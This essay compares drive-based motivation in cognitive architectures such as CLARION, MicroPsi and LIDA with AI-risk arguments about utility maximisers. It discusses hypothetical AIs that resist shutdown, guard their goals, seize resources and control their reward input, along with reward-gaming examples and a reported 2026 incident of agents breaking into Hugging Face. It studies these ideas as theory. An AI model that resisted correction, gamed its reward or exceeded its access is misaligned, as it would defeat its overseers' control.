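Suppose a simulated forager can look for food or join its group. Looking for food has a relevance of 1 to the food drive and 0 to the affiliation drive. Joining the group has a relevance of 1 to affiliation and 0.2 to food, because the others sometimes share. The stimulus for both drives is 0.5, the deficit for affiliation is 0.6, and the softmax noise is 0.1. With the tutorial's settings, the affiliation drive stays at 0.35, and the other values depend on how hungry the forager is.

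| Food deficit | Food drive | Strength of "find food" | Strength of "join group" | Chance of joining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.475 | 0.475 | 0.445 | 43% |
| 0.8 | 0.380 | 0.380 | 0.426 | 61% |
| 0.1 | 0.048 | 0.048 | 0.360 | 96% |

In the second row, hunger is the strongest drive, but joining the group is the strongest goal because it serves both drives. CLARION also has a winner-take-all method, which picks the strongest drive and then the goal that best serves it. With that method, the forager in this row would look for food.

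The agent could waste time switching between two goals of similar strength, so CLARION adds a bonus to the current goal. If the forager in the second row is already looking for food and the bonus is 0.1, "find food" rises to 0.48 and becomes the stronger goal. The bonus has some of the effect of a commitment in PRS, but a large enough change in the drives will overcome it.

### From goals to actions

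The goal then becomes part of the input to action selection, which runs as follows:

1. The action subsystem reads the senses, working memory and the current goal.
2. A neural network calculates a Q-value for each action and picks one by softmax.
3. The explicit rules that match the situation also propose actions, and the subsystem picks one of those.
4. The subsystem chooses at random between the two proposals, with probabilities that the metacognitive subsystem can adjust.
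5. The agent acts, and the metacognitive subsystem turns the result into a reward by checking how far it satisfies the goal and the drives.
6. Both levels learn from the result.

The fifth step supplies a reward. In Soar, a programmer has to write the reward into the reward-link or calculate it from the agent's appraisal of its situation. Wilson and colleagues point out that the world changes after each action but provides no numerical reward, so something inside the agent has to judge whether the change was good. In CLARION the drives help make that judgement, but people still choose the drives, their gains and the scoring method.

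### A simulation of people under observation

In a 2003 experiment led by Alan Lambert, people saw a black or a white face and then had to identify an object as a gun or a tool. One group answered in private, and the other expected to have to deal with their answers in public. The experimenters estimated how much control people had over their answers by taking the rate of correct answers when the face and object fitted the racial stereotype and subtracting the rate of stereotypical errors when they did not. The estimate was about 0.6 in private and 0.53 in public.

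Wilson, Helie and Sun, in *The Motivational and Meta-Cognitive Subsystems*, simulated this with the honour drive. Its deficit represented a person's general anxiety, and its stimulus was different for the two groups. The drive's strength *x* set the probability that explicit rules, rather than the neural network, would decide the answer:

P = −0.38x² + 0.20x + 0.58.

This curve peaks at about 0.61 when *x* is 0.26 and falls to 0.53 when *x* reaches 0.71. A little concern about honour therefore improves control slightly, but a lot makes it worse. The model's control estimates were 0.60 and 0.53.

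This fit is close, but the modellers chose a curve that peaks almost exactly at the level people reached in private, and they trained the network in advance to show a bias like people's. The model still did not reproduce one change in that bias. For white faces, the estimated chance of a stereotyped answer when control failed fell from 0.53 in private to 0.49 in public among people, but rose from 0.50 to 0.51 in the model.

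The simulation shows that a drive can produce this pattern, but it is weak evidence that the drive is honour. Murayama and Jach, in *A critique of motivation constructs to explain higher-order behavior*, similarly object that much of psychology names a need as the cause of a behaviour without explaining what the need is or how it produces the behaviour. CLARION answers the second part of the objection by specifying every step from the drive to the action, but the drive's origin and settings remain assumptions.

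### PSI and MicroPsi

The psychologist Dietrich Dörner developed a similar design in his PSI theory, and Joscha Bach built the MicroPsi architecture on it. In PSI, a *demand* is something the system needs, and an *urge* is the signal that the need is unmet. Some demands are physiological and others are social. *MicroPsi FutureAI Spring 2016* (Bach, 2015) also lists two cognitive urges, for competence and for reducing uncertainty. These give an agent a reason to practise and explore when it is neither hungry nor in danger.

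*Functional Modeling of Personality Properties Based on Motivational Traits* defines a demand by a target value, the current deviation from it, a weight, and three rates of change: gain (the satisfaction from a good event), loss (the penalty from a bad one), and decay (how fast the deviation grows if nothing happens). Different settings produce different personalities. An agent with a high weight for affiliation and a low one for competence, for example, will spend more effort on seeking company than on improving its skills.

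MicroPsi chooses a motive based on the strength of the urge, its urgency and the expected chance of success. Urgency aside, the basic idea is to multiply the other two. Suppose an agent has an urge of 0.8 for energy but only a 0.2 chance of finding any, and an urge of 0.3 for company with a 0.9 chance of success. The scores are 0.16 and 0.27, so the agent looks for company. In CLARION's voting scheme, by contrast, a goal that is unlikely to succeed loses strength only if the relevance numbers reflect that.

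Urgency has to be separate from the strength of a need because a weak need may have a short deadline. Someone who is only slightly hungry may still go to a shop that closes in ten minutes. The agent favours its current motive to avoid constantly switching between motives, much as CLARION does with its bonus.

MicroPsi generates a pleasure signal when an event satisfies a need and a pain signal when an event frustrates one. The agent learns from these signals which situations and actions affect which needs. It is therefore a reward-trained agent, but its rewards come from several needs that rise and fall separately.

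### Maes's behaviour network and LIDA

At the end of the 1980s, the computer scientist Pattie Maes designed a network that chooses actions without first choosing a goal. Each possible action is a node with a list of preconditions and a list of the facts it would make true or false. The present situation adds activation to actions whose preconditions hold, and the agent's goals add activation to actions that would achieve them. Goals already achieved reduce the activation of actions that would undo them.

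Activation also spreads between actions. If the tea-making robot used such a network, the goal of tea would activate *Boil*. The kettle is empty, so *Boil* can't run yet and passes activation back to *Fill*, which would satisfy the missing precondition. An action that can run also passes activation forward to the actions it would make possible. Of the actions that can run, the robot carries out the one with the highest activation, provided it exceeds a threshold. If no action qualifies, the network lowers the threshold and spreads activation again.

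The robot fills the kettle and then boils it, although it has never represented that sequence as a plan. It keeps to its task when more of the activation comes from goals, and takes advantage of whatever is at hand when more comes from the situation. Activation is not a probability or a value, so an action can become highly active because many others would benefit from it, even if none of them is likely to lead to anything the robot needs.

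LIDA, an architecture that Stan Franklin and his colleagues developed at the University of Memphis, uses a version of this network to make its final choice of action. LIDA implements global workspace theory, in which many processes compete for attention and the winner broadcasts its content to all the others. Several times a second, LIDA interprets its surroundings, selects the most salient part to broadcast, and retrieves actions that fit it. The behaviour network then picks one. Feelings such as thirst supply the motivation by making some events more salient, which affects what LIDA attends to, and some actions more active, which affects what it does in response.

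### Sloman's generators and filters

The philosopher Aaron Sloman treated motivation as a design problem. In *What sort of architecture is required for a human-like agent?* (1996), he wrote that the overall architecture is the most important choice in building such an agent, and that questions about particular mechanisms are best settled in that context. In the design he and his colleagues worked on, motives come from many small *generators*, each with a single concern. In a robot nursemaid, for example, a safety generator checks the robot's beliefs, finds that a baby is close to a ditch, and creates a motive to move the baby.

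Generators run all the time and could produce too many motives for the robot's slower reasoning to handle, so a filter limits which ones reach it. Each new motive has an *insistence*, a quick estimate of how much attention it deserves, and passes the filter only if its insistence exceeds a threshold. The threshold can rise when the robot is doing something difficult. If the threshold is 0.6, a motive about a baby near a ditch, with an insistence of 0.9, gets through, but one about a half-empty battery, with an insistence of 0.4, does not. The robot still has to judge how important a motive is after it passes the filter, and may postpone or reject it.

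This separates the power to interrupt from the power to decide, which Simon's thresholds combine. Its main weakness is as a psychological theory. Sun and colleagues object that most computational models of emotion, from this early work onwards, lack detailed comparisons with quantitative human data.

Sloman also rejected the assumption that a motive must serve some reward. In *Architecture-Based Motivation vs Reward-Based Motivation* (2009), he argued that a mechanism could create a motive much as a reflex creates a movement. A child who sees some blocks can want to stack them without expecting pleasure from the stack or believing that stacking is useful. Evolution may have preserved the mechanism because ancestors who played in this way learned things that later helped them survive, but the child's mind need not represent that benefit at all.

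One reply is that the child must find stacking rewarding, or it would not do it. If "rewarding" only means that the child pursues stacking, the reply is true of every motive and so doesn't explain any. If it means that the child stacks in order to get a signal its brain produces when the stack goes up, the reply is a factual claim that could be wrong. Watching the child will not easily show whether that claim is true, because a curiosity drive that works through reward, such as those in CLARION and MicroPsi, could produce the same play.

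Sloman's argument is correct, however, as a claim about what designers can build, and PRS proves it. When a request triggers a plan, a PRS agent adopts an intention without predicting any reward, and it would do the same if it had no reward signal.

### Which design comes nearest to maximising expected value

Of these architectures, MicroPsi comes closest to maximising expected utility when it chooses what to pursue. It multiplies the strength of an urge by the chance of success, which gives an expected value of the same form as the *PG* in ACT-R's old formula, except that the agent's own condition sets the value of the goal. But each score covers only one need. If a trip to find water would also exhaust the agent, its need for rest does not reduce the score for water.

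Later versions of MicroPsi take more account of the future. They give each expected event a reward, a certainty and an estimate of the agent's skill in dealing with it, and they discount the reward by dividing it by 1 + *kt*, where *t* is the delay and *k* is a constant. This form of discounting can reverse an agent's preferences as time passes. Suppose *k* is 1 and an agent chooses between a reward of 0.5 after 1 hour and a reward of 0.8 after 3 hours. Their present values are 0.25 and 0.20, so it takes the smaller reward. Ten hours earlier, the values would have been about 0.042 and 0.057, and it would have planned to wait for the larger one. An agent that chose by these values would abandon its plan although only the time had changed, and no single ranking of the two outcomes fits both choices.

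CLARION's action selection is the better candidate for expected-utility maximisation. The architecture chooses goals by adding up votes from several needs, and its Q-values estimate a reward for satisfying needs and achieving goals. A well-trained agent with a fixed goal would therefore come close to maximising its expected satisfaction, apart from noise and the influence of the explicit rules. When the goal or the drives change, the same event earns a different reward.

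Gomez and Sun (2024), in *A "Rational" Framework for Self-Control*, do describe CLARION in terms of utility maximisation. However, the options that their utility ranks are degrees of explicit thinking, from acting entirely on habit (0) to acting entirely on rules (1). The utility of a given degree is

U = degree × (α × value of the goal − c),

where *c* is the cost of explicit thought, α is a constant, and the value of the goal is the strength of each drive times how far the goal would satisfy it, summed over the active drives. This formula helps decide how hard to think about an action, and other parts of the architecture choose the action.

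Maes's network and LIDA are further from maximising, because activation depends on opportunities and other actions as well as goals. Sloman's generators are the furthest, since they can create a motive before anything in the agent has estimated its value. All of these agents might still be representable as maximisers in some environments, but expected utility theory describes very little of how they work.

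### What changes when a need can be satisfied

Once the forager in CLARION has eaten, its food drive almost vanishes, and it nearly always joins the group instead. An agent whose utility increases with every meal would prefer another meal however many it has had. Wilson and colleagues describe the aim as a moderate mean, since the best level of satisfaction is often neither the highest nor the lowest.

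Lynch's Mockingbird, a design for a program that improvises music with a human player, creates variety using two drives, one towards musical tension and one towards relaxation, each with its own threshold. A long quiet passage strengthens the drive towards tension until the program switches to the goal of raising the tension. As the music grows more tense, that drive weakens and the drive towards relaxation strengthens. A CLARION agent can also come to rest if no drive is above its threshold. Lynch was describing work in progress and did not report any test of the music's quality.

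Satisfaction can also change how an agent thinks. Gomez and Sun applied their formula to an experiment in which some people had to ignore distracting words in a video before taking two memory tests. In the simulation, this effort partly satisfied the drive for achievement. For the group that had to ignore the words, the drive began at 0.7 and the goal satisfied it to a degree of 0.9, giving a value of 0.63. With α at 1 and *c* at 0.16, fully explicit thought has a utility of 0.47. If the drive falls below about 0.18, the utility becomes negative and the agent does better by relying on habit.

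| | Ignored the words | Watched freely |
|---|---|---|
| People, first test | 32.9 | 34.7 |
| Model, first test | 31.8 | 35.1 |
| People, second test | 34.9 | 38.3 |
| Model, second test | 33.5 | 38.0 |

The model shows a difference in the same direction as the people did, but Gomez and Sun report that neither difference was statistically significant, so there may have been no effect to explain.

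An agent's priorities can shift without the agent being irrational. A person who buys a sandwich at noon and refuses an identical one at one o'clock is not the victim of a money pump, because they have eaten in between. If outcomes include the agent's internal state, a utility function can rank a meal high when the agent is hungry and low when it is full. A need that can be satisfied is therefore compatible with maximising expected utility, and rules out only a utility function that keeps rising with the amount of one thing.

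Whether the agent looks ahead also matters. Decay ensures that hunger returns, so an agent that plans for next month might fill a warehouse with food even though it isn't hungry today, while a forager that responds only to its present drives would not. Drives also differ in how fully they can be satisfied. In the tutorial's sample settings, affiliation never falls below 0.20, however much company the agent has had. The drive to avoid danger depends on the present threat and the agent's sensitivity to it, so a year of safety does not weaken the response to the next threat.

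The equation uses the deficit the agent perceives. If a robot's fuel gauge sticks at empty, its drive to refuel will stay high even when the tank is full, and the robot may keep returning to the pump.

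## The risk arguments that assume a utility maximiser

Unlike the CLARION forager, the agent in the best-known arguments about AI risk never has enough, because a little more money or security would always raise its expected utility. The word "drive" also appears in these arguments, but there it means an instrumental goal, which an agent pursues because it helps the agent achieve some other goal. According to the arguments, such goals appear even if no designer builds them in.

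### Four premises and a conclusion

The versions differ in detail, but most of them fit this outline:

1. Sufficiently capable agents maximise expected utility.
2. Their utility depends on lasting outcomes in the world.
3. For most utility functions of this kind, it helps to gain resources, to stay switched on and to keep the same utility function, so the agents will try to do these things.
4. Their utility functions will differ from what people want.
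5. Conflict between these agents and people is therefore likely.

Premise 1 requires only that the agent be a representable maximiser. The usual defence is the coherence argument that an agent whose choices fit no utility function can be led into avoidable losses. On its own, the premise establishes very little, since even Shah's twitching creature, which has no use for money, maximises some utility function. Premise 2 excludes utility functions like the creature's, along with those that concern only the next minute or only how the agent acts.

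Thorstad (2026) points out in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that premise 3 combines two separate claims, that resources would help with an agent's goal and that the agent would pursue them. The second claim requires more than a utility function that fits the agent's past choices. Suppose a lookup table copies a maximiser's choices in a thousand familiar situations but has no entry for somebody reaching for the off switch. An explicit maximiser with a good model of the world can work out that being off would lower its expected utility, but the table has no way to do this. The utility function must therefore also describe what the agent does in new situations, and the clearest case of this is an explicit maximiser. To protect its utility function, an agent must also be able to foresee how a change to it would affect its later choices.

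Premise 4 concerns where the utility function comes from. A programmer may write down the wrong one. A reward-trained agent can go wrong in two further ways, and Thorstad gives examples of both. In one case, trainers wanted a system to stack a red toy brick on a blue one but rewarded it for the red brick's height, and it learned to stand the red brick on end. In the other, the reward was right, but an agent trained to open chests with keys learned to collect keys and ignored the chests.

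### Omohundro's chess robot

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro presented the argument to people building general AI systems at a conference in Memphis in March 2008. The accompanying paper, *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), defines a drive as a tendency that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts it. The transcript, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), extends the claim to nearly every sufficiently powerful system, including all those presented at the conference. The systems it lists include production systems, neural networks and theorem provers.

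Omohundro did not say that a production system maximises utility. The claim was that a powerful one would rebuild itself until it did:

1. An agent that improves its own software will perform better from then on, whatever its goal.
2. A careless change could alter the goal, so the agent first studies itself and makes its goals explicit.
3. Goals can conflict, as when a robot must choose between chess and draughts, so the agent needs a utility function to weigh them.
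4. Inconsistent preferences waste resources, as in a money pump, so the agent removes them.

The agent ends up as an explicit maximiser, whatever it was at the start. If its utility is the number of chess games it wins, it will resist being unplugged, because it can't win games when it is off. It will also guard its utility function, and will take computing power and money from others unless that function penalises this.

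The argument is weakest at the start of this process, where Omohundro assumes that the system can predict the effects of its actions, including changes to its own code, and chooses actions by those effects. A system that only matches rules to its current situation need not do either. The example also depends on a goal with no upper limit, since a robot whose goal was to win one game this afternoon would have much less use for a second computer.

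Omohundro allowed some exceptions to goal preservation. An agent might delete part of its utility function if storing it took too many resources, or add a taste for revenge to make a threat credible. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro 2013) adds that a very poor system might accept payment for changing its goals. Southan, Ward and Semler, in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, go further and deny that instrumental rationality requires an agent to keep its goals at all. They argue that an agent that gives up a goal no longer has it, so it is not failing to take the means to any goal it has. Even if they are right about what counts as irrational, an explicit maximiser that compares futures by its present utility function will usually still rate a change to that function badly.

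### Yudkowsky and Bostrom on alien goals

Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made much of the case for premise 4. He argued that human minds occupy a tiny part of a vast space of possible minds, so we can't assume that an artificial mind will want what we want. One of his examples is a neural network that learns from photographs to recognise smiling people. The training pictures never include a microscopic smiley face, so nothing ensures that the network will reject one. If a very powerful AI used that network to measure human happiness, it might fill the galaxy with tiny smiley faces.

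The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the argument's standard terms. His *orthogonality thesis* holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. His *instrumental convergence thesis* holds that some things would help with a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. These include survival, unchanged goals, better reasoning, better technology and resources. An agent that wanted only to calculate the digits of pi would have a reason to acquire unlimited material for building computers and to remove anyone who might interfere.

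Bostrom states this argument in terms of goals, not utility functions, so it could apply to an agent that fails the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. But it still requires an agent that keeps looking for ways to do better. An agent whose goal is to compute the digits of pi can always compute another one, whereas GPS stopped when it reached its goal of finding a proof.

### Russell's standard model and Hutter's AIXI

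Stuart Russell, co-author of the most widely used AI textbook, thinks the problem lies in how the whole field works. In what he calls the standard model, people give a machine a fixed objective and the machine optimises it. Thorstad quotes Russell's example of an AI that must cure cancer as fast as possible and gives tumours to every living person to test drugs. Russell also gave the best-known summary of premise 3, that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead.

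His remedy keeps the maximiser but makes it uncertain about its objective. Suppose a robot is considering an action that its owner will value at +10 with probability 0.6 and at −10 with probability 0.4. The robot's objective is to maximise value to the owner, who knows which value is right. If the robot acts at once, its expected utility is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If it switches itself off, its expected utility is 0. If it waits and lets the owner switch it off when the action is bad, its expected utility is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, so it has a reason to leave the switch alone. That reason disappears if the robot becomes certain about the value, and it weakens if the owner often makes mistakes. The risk argument therefore depends on what the utility function contains and how sure of it the agent is, because maximising expected utility does not by itself make an agent resist being switched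 off.

The purest explicit maximiser in this literature is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined in 2000 as a mathematical ideal of general intelligence. At each step, AIXI considers every computer program *q* that would have produced its experience so far. It rates a way of behaving, π, by

V(π) = Σ_q 2^(−ℓ(q)) × (total future reward that π earns if q is the true environment),

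where ℓ(q) is the length of the program in bits, and it takes the next action of the best π. Shorter programs count for more. Suppose only two programs fit the evidence, one of 10 bits and one of 13, so the shorter has eight times the weight. Action A would earn 5 if the shorter program is right and 50 if the longer one is. Action B would earn 8 in both cases. The weighted average for A is (8 × 5 + 1 × 50) / 9 = 10, so AIXI chooses A.

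Nobody can build AIXI, because it would have to run infinitely many programs, some of which never finish. It also fits the outline imperfectly. Its utility is the reward that arrives at its input, not a state of the world, so seizing control of the input could score as well as doing the task. Omohundro discussed the same problem in a chess robot whose goal is to raise the number in its win counter. The equation also treats the agent as separate from its environment, so it has no built-in way to represent the possibility that the world could destroy the machine AIXI runs on.

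### A theorem about staying switched on

Turner, Smith and colleagues proved a version of premise 3 in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019). A small decision tree illustrates the main idea. An agent can either switch itself off, which leads to outcome O, or stay on and later choose between outcomes A and B. All three outcomes are permanent. We don't know what the agent wants, so we consider every way of assigning rewards of 1, 2 and 3 to the three outcomes.

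| Reward for O | Reward for A | Reward for B | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | switch off |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | switch off |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | stay on |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | stay on |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | stay on |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | stay on |

Staying on is best in four of the six cases. Swapping the rewards of O and A in any row where switching off is best gives a row where staying on is best. This turns the first row into the third and the second into the fourth, and staying on is also best in the two remaining rows. With 99 outcomes available after staying on, it would be best in 99 of every 100 cases.

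The theorem generalises this swap. Suppose the lasting outcomes an agent can reach after action A include a relabelled copy of those it can reach after action B, and the agent can reach each group only through its own action. Then, for any reward function, at least as many rearrangements of its rewards favour A as favour B. Turner and colleagues define the *power* of a state as the average, over many reward functions, of the best the agent can achieve from there. If each reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a state with one outcome has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw, and a state with two has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws.

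These results concern agents that always act optimally in a finite world they can fully observe. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that such agents would also accumulate resources at the expense of others. They also acknowledge that designers usually try to write a good reward function, so the six rows need not be equally likely in practice.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends the result beyond optimal agents to a wide range of decision procedures whose choices change when someone changes their target. One example is a satisficer that accepts any outcome worth at least 2 and picks one of those outcomes at random. In the four rows of the table where O is worth 2 or 3, it switches off half the time, and in the other two it never does. Averaged over the table, it stays on two-thirds of the time, as often as the maximiser.

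Thorstad's best objection is to the way outcomes are counted. Suppose the designers replace the off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting different sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland has ten outcomes and staying awake has two, ten-twelfths of the rearrangements favour Dreamland. If we trust this count, designers can easily remove the danger by adding harmless states. Replying that a sensible agent would see little difference between one sheep and the next concedes that counting states is a poor guide to what agents value. Being switched off was a single state only because somebody drew the tree that way. The theorem is sound, but it doesn't determine how to divide the real world into outcomes.

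### Drawing an agent's desires at random

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, accepts for the sake of argument that a superintelligent agent, called Sia, has desires drawn at random from all possible desires, and asks what standard decision theory predicts she will do. In a single choice between two acts, it gives no prediction, because Sia is as likely to prefer one as the other. With three or more acts, she is slightly more likely to choose those that leave less to chance. In one illustration, the probabilities of her choosing each of three acts are 38, 33 and 29 per cent.

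Sequences of choices are different. Suppose there are five prizes, and Sia can take today's or wait for tomorrow's. Four of the five plans begin with waiting, so she will probably wait. The table above shows the same effect, and Gallow accepts it as a real bias towards choices that allow more choices later. There is also a bias towards keeping one's desires.

Gallow denies that a bias towards later choices is a bias towards survival. In one example, Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, after which she gets the same choice again if she is still alive. With up to ten rounds, only one of the eleven plans takes the safe option at once, so a randomly motivated Sia would probably pull the trigger. An act can also be more likely than each of its alternatives and still be very unlikely. For example, people asked for a number between one and a billion favour round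 numbers, but few will say 500,000,000.

How much this proves depends on what "random" means. Gallow draws Sia's desire for each possible world independently, so learning that she loves one world tells us nothing about how she feels about a nearly identical one. In real goals, desires for similar worlds are related. An agent that wants paperclips will feel the same about two worlds that differ only in the position of a leaf, and money could help it in nearly all worlds. Drawing desires independently hides this kind of usefulness. Replying to comments on a draft of *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow said that critics should object to the probability distribution over desires, and asked which one they would use instead.

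Turner and colleagues derive a tendency to avoid being shut down by treating all rearrangements of the rewards alike, and Gallow derives much weaker results by treating worlds as unrelated. Neither method describes how an actual system acquires its goals. Gallow also observes that a system trained for a task seems more likely to want to do that task than to want any of the many alternatives.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends a narrower claim that does not depend on how we count. Suppose there are three outcomes. In a weak position, an agent gets the outcome it chooses half the time, and otherwise gets one of the three at random. In a strong position, it gets its choice 80 per cent of the time. Every expected-utility maximiser that is not indifferent between all three outcomes prefers the strong position. If an agent's utilities for the outcomes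 are 1, 0.5 and 0, its expected utility is 0.75 in the weak position and 0.9 in the strong one. It would accept up to a one-in-six risk of the worst outcome for the chance to move from the weak position to the strong one.

But real options are seldom so easy to compare, since most choices open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no measure of power that ignores the agent's goals can rank every pair of options. The prediction is most useful when an agent has a chance of near-total control, which would help with almost any goal. Tarsney also calls expected-utility maximisation a substantive assumption and doubts the usual argument that optimisation will produce it.

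### From useful power to conflict

Even an agent that values power may not value it enough to harm anyone. Thorstad would find money useful but would not rob a bank, even with no risk of arrest, because he also cares about other people and the law. The argument therefore needs the much stronger claim that agents would pursue power to the point of catastrophe. Misalignment alone does not establish this, since a system that cared slightly too much about green tea would be misaligned without being dangerous. A utility function can include concern for other people and the law, so this objection applies more to premise 4 than to the idea of a maximiser.

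Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, argues that an agent with no concern for people might still cooperate with them, depending on how the expected utility of conflict compares with that of cooperation. Suppose an AI values victory at 1, defeat at 0, and a peaceful share of the world's resources at 0.6. It should attack only if its chance of winning exceeds 60 per cent. This makes moderately capable systems less dangerous than Omohundro's account suggests, but it gives little reason to expect cooperation from a system that is almost certain to win, or from one to which people offer nothing.

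### Loosemore's objection to the design

Some builders of general AI systems thought the arguments described a machine that could not work. The most detailed attack was *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014) by the AI researcher Richard Loosemore, named after a scenario in which an AI told to maximise human pleasure puts everyone on a drip. Loosemore argues that such stories assume a "Canonical Logical AI", which reasons with symbols that stand for things in the world, divides its goals into subgoals, and has a module that seeks to maximise expected utility. He traces this module to means-ends analysis in the work of Newell and Simon. However, their program GPS had no utility function over states of the world, so the utility maximiser that causes the harm in these stories is a later addition.

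Loosemore's central objection is that this machine contradicts itself. A superintelligence would know that its concepts are vague, its probabilities uncertain and its searches incomplete. When its programmers protest that the drip is a mistake, it ought to treat the protest as evidence that its reasoning failed. In the stories it replies, in effect, that it doesn't care. Loosemore calls the assumption behind this reply the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility, and concludes that a machine clever enough to be dangerous would notice the contradiction and redesign itself.

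Loosemore's alternative is "swarm relaxation", in which many simple units adjust to one another until they satisfy as many weak constraints as possible. Goals would be spread through the system in the same way, so no single faulty line of code could control the whole system. Loosemore claimed that the roughly seven billion humans are working examples of this design, and that the other design has no working examples.

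The main reply distinguishes mistakes about facts from differences in goals. In 2013 the writer Rob Bensinger answered an earlier version of Loosemore's argument in an essay, *The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care*. If a machine's utility function counts pleasure, the machine learns from the protest that the programmers meant something else, but not that the drip fails to produce pleasure. It can admit that it is fallible about everything in the world and still have no reason to change course. Yudkowsky had made a similar point against the computer scientist Bill Hibbard, who asked how an AI could be clever enough to control the galaxy yet unable to tell a smiley face from a person. Yudkowsky's answer was that the AI could tell them apart, but its code would not make it act on the difference.

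This reply rebuts the charge of contradiction but doesn't answer Loosemore's other point, that the designers could include code that checks each plan with them first. Yudkowsky thought such code an extremely good idea, but warned that an AI told to maximise its programmers' satisfaction might rewire their brains. Loosemore found this odd, since the AI was supposed to ask before it acted. Yudkowsky is right about a machine that treats the programmers' satisfaction as a quantity to maximise, since rewiring them may score highest. Loosemore is right about a machine that must get approval before it carries out any plan, a condition that rules out plans as a prohibit preference does in Soar. Rewiring would fail that condition because nobody approved it. The danger from this second machine depends on whether it can find actions that the check doesn't cover, or remove the check.

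The argument that cites seven billion humans as evidence is weaker. People do consider context, but some also seize power and ignore protests. Goals spread through a network may be less brittle and still not be benevolent.

### Goertzel's doubts, and who read whom

Ben Goertzel, who leads the OpenCog architecture project, objected to the premises about goals. In a 2010 blog post on what he called the "Scary Idea" of the Singularity Institute (later MIRI), he granted that a mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not care about people. He replied that nobody builds AI that way, and that people would design the system, teach it and live alongside it. In a 2015 review of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, he added that Bostrom and Yudkowsky treat intelligent systems as reward maximisers, and contrasted this with a view of intelligence as open-ended growth in which goals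 change as the mind does.

The usual answer is that an AI designed by humans may still not have human goals, as with the agent that collected keys. Goertzel's point still counts against arguments that rely on random draws, and Gallow later makes a similar remark about training. The claim about open-ended growth is harder to assess. It removes the fixed utility function from the argument, but a mind whose goals keep changing could also come to want something harmful.

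The two sides knew of each other. Goertzel co-edited the 2007 collection *Artificial General Intelligence*, which has chapters by both Hutter and Yudkowsky, and whose preface says that many of the contributors disagree with the editors. He and Stan Franklin, the creator of LIDA, also helped edit the volume that published Omohundro's paper. Loosemore and Goertzel wrote a chapter for a 2012 book that also had one by MIRI's Luke Muehlhauser and Louie Helm, whom Loosemore later attacked. Loosemore posted the nanny essay on LessWrong, the forum where many of his opponents wrote, under the title *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*.

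The risk theorists and the architecture builders paid more attention to each other's conclusions than to the details behind them. Omohundro mentions production systems once in his talk, in a list, and does not examine how any of them chooses an action. Turner and colleagues relate their theorem to work in economics, biology and machine learning, but not to cognitive architectures. Loosemore cites six works by Omohundro, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser, and one on GPS, but none on Soar, ACT-R, PRS or CLARION. The builders who joined the debate came mostly from the small community around the general-AI conferences, and they defended designs they hoped to build. A few talks and reference lists can't establish what everyone had read, but in these exchanges neither side tested the risk arguments' premises against an architecture that was already running.

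## Whether capable agents must become expected-utility maximisers

Omohundro expected a powerful system to remove the inconsistencies from its preferences because they would waste its resources. This coherence argument is the main defence of the premise that capable agents maximise expected utility. Yudkowsky gives one of its best-known statements in Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*. He begins by asking why an AI would care about a formula just because academics like it, and proposes that an agent loses something by ignoring the formula.

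### A money pump in numbers

Suppose a booking program has 100 dollars and a reservation for a central hotel room. It prefers a quiet room to a central one, a sea-view room to a quiet one, and a central room to a sea-view one. It will pay 5 dollars each time to switch to a room it prefers.

| Trade | Room afterwards | Money left |
|---|---|---|
| none yet | central | 100 |
| 1 | quiet | 95 |
| 2 | sea view | 90 |
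| 3 | central | 85 |

After three trades, the program has the room it started with and 15 dollars less. If the hotel keeps making the same offers, the money runs out after 20 trades. No utility function over rooms fits these choices, because it would have to rank each room above itself.

The coherence argument generalises from such cases:

1. If an agent violates any of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, someone can lead it into a loss that it could have avoided.
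2. Sufficiently capable agents avoid such losses.
3. They therefore satisfy the axioms, so some utility function describes their choices.

The booking program supports step 1 only for cycles. Shah gives a short proof of this part. Let p(x, y) be the most an agent would pay to switch from x to y, with a negative number meaning that someone would have to pay the agent. If no series of trades can bring the agent back to where it started with less money, then

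p(x, y) > 0 and p(y, z) > 0 imply p(z, x) < 0.

Suppose p(x, y) is the price an agent will pay to switch from x to y. If p(x, y) + p(y, z) + p(z, x) were more than zero, a trader could collect that amount by taking the agent from x to y to z and back to x. The proof assumes that the agent can put a price on every switch, so its preferences have no gaps.

### What the conclusion predicts

Shah objects that even if the argument works, we cannot use its conclusion to predict what the agent will do, because any behaviour maximises some utility function over whole histories of the world. For example, the booking program's utility function might favour a quiet room at two o'clock, a sea view at three and a central room at four. In that case, it spent 15 dollars on three changes that it preferred. AI Impacts similarly points out that an airline has not exploited someone who pays to fly to Paris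 and pays again to fly home.

Shah also imagines a world without chance, in which an AI can foresee everything. Most of the axioms concern lotteries, so in that world they require little more than rankings without cycles. It would be strange if that alone made the AI dangerous, so the danger would have to come from what it ranks highly.

The money pump harms the program only if its preferences are about rooms and money, and not about the order of events. In 2026, one defender of the coherence argument justified this assumption by arguing that reinforcement learning usually grades later outcomes, so strategies that run in circles score badly and training removes them. The defender's example was a July 2026 test during which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The break-in is good evidence that trained agents can pursue an outcome through many steps, but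 it does not show that their preferences satisfy the axioms.

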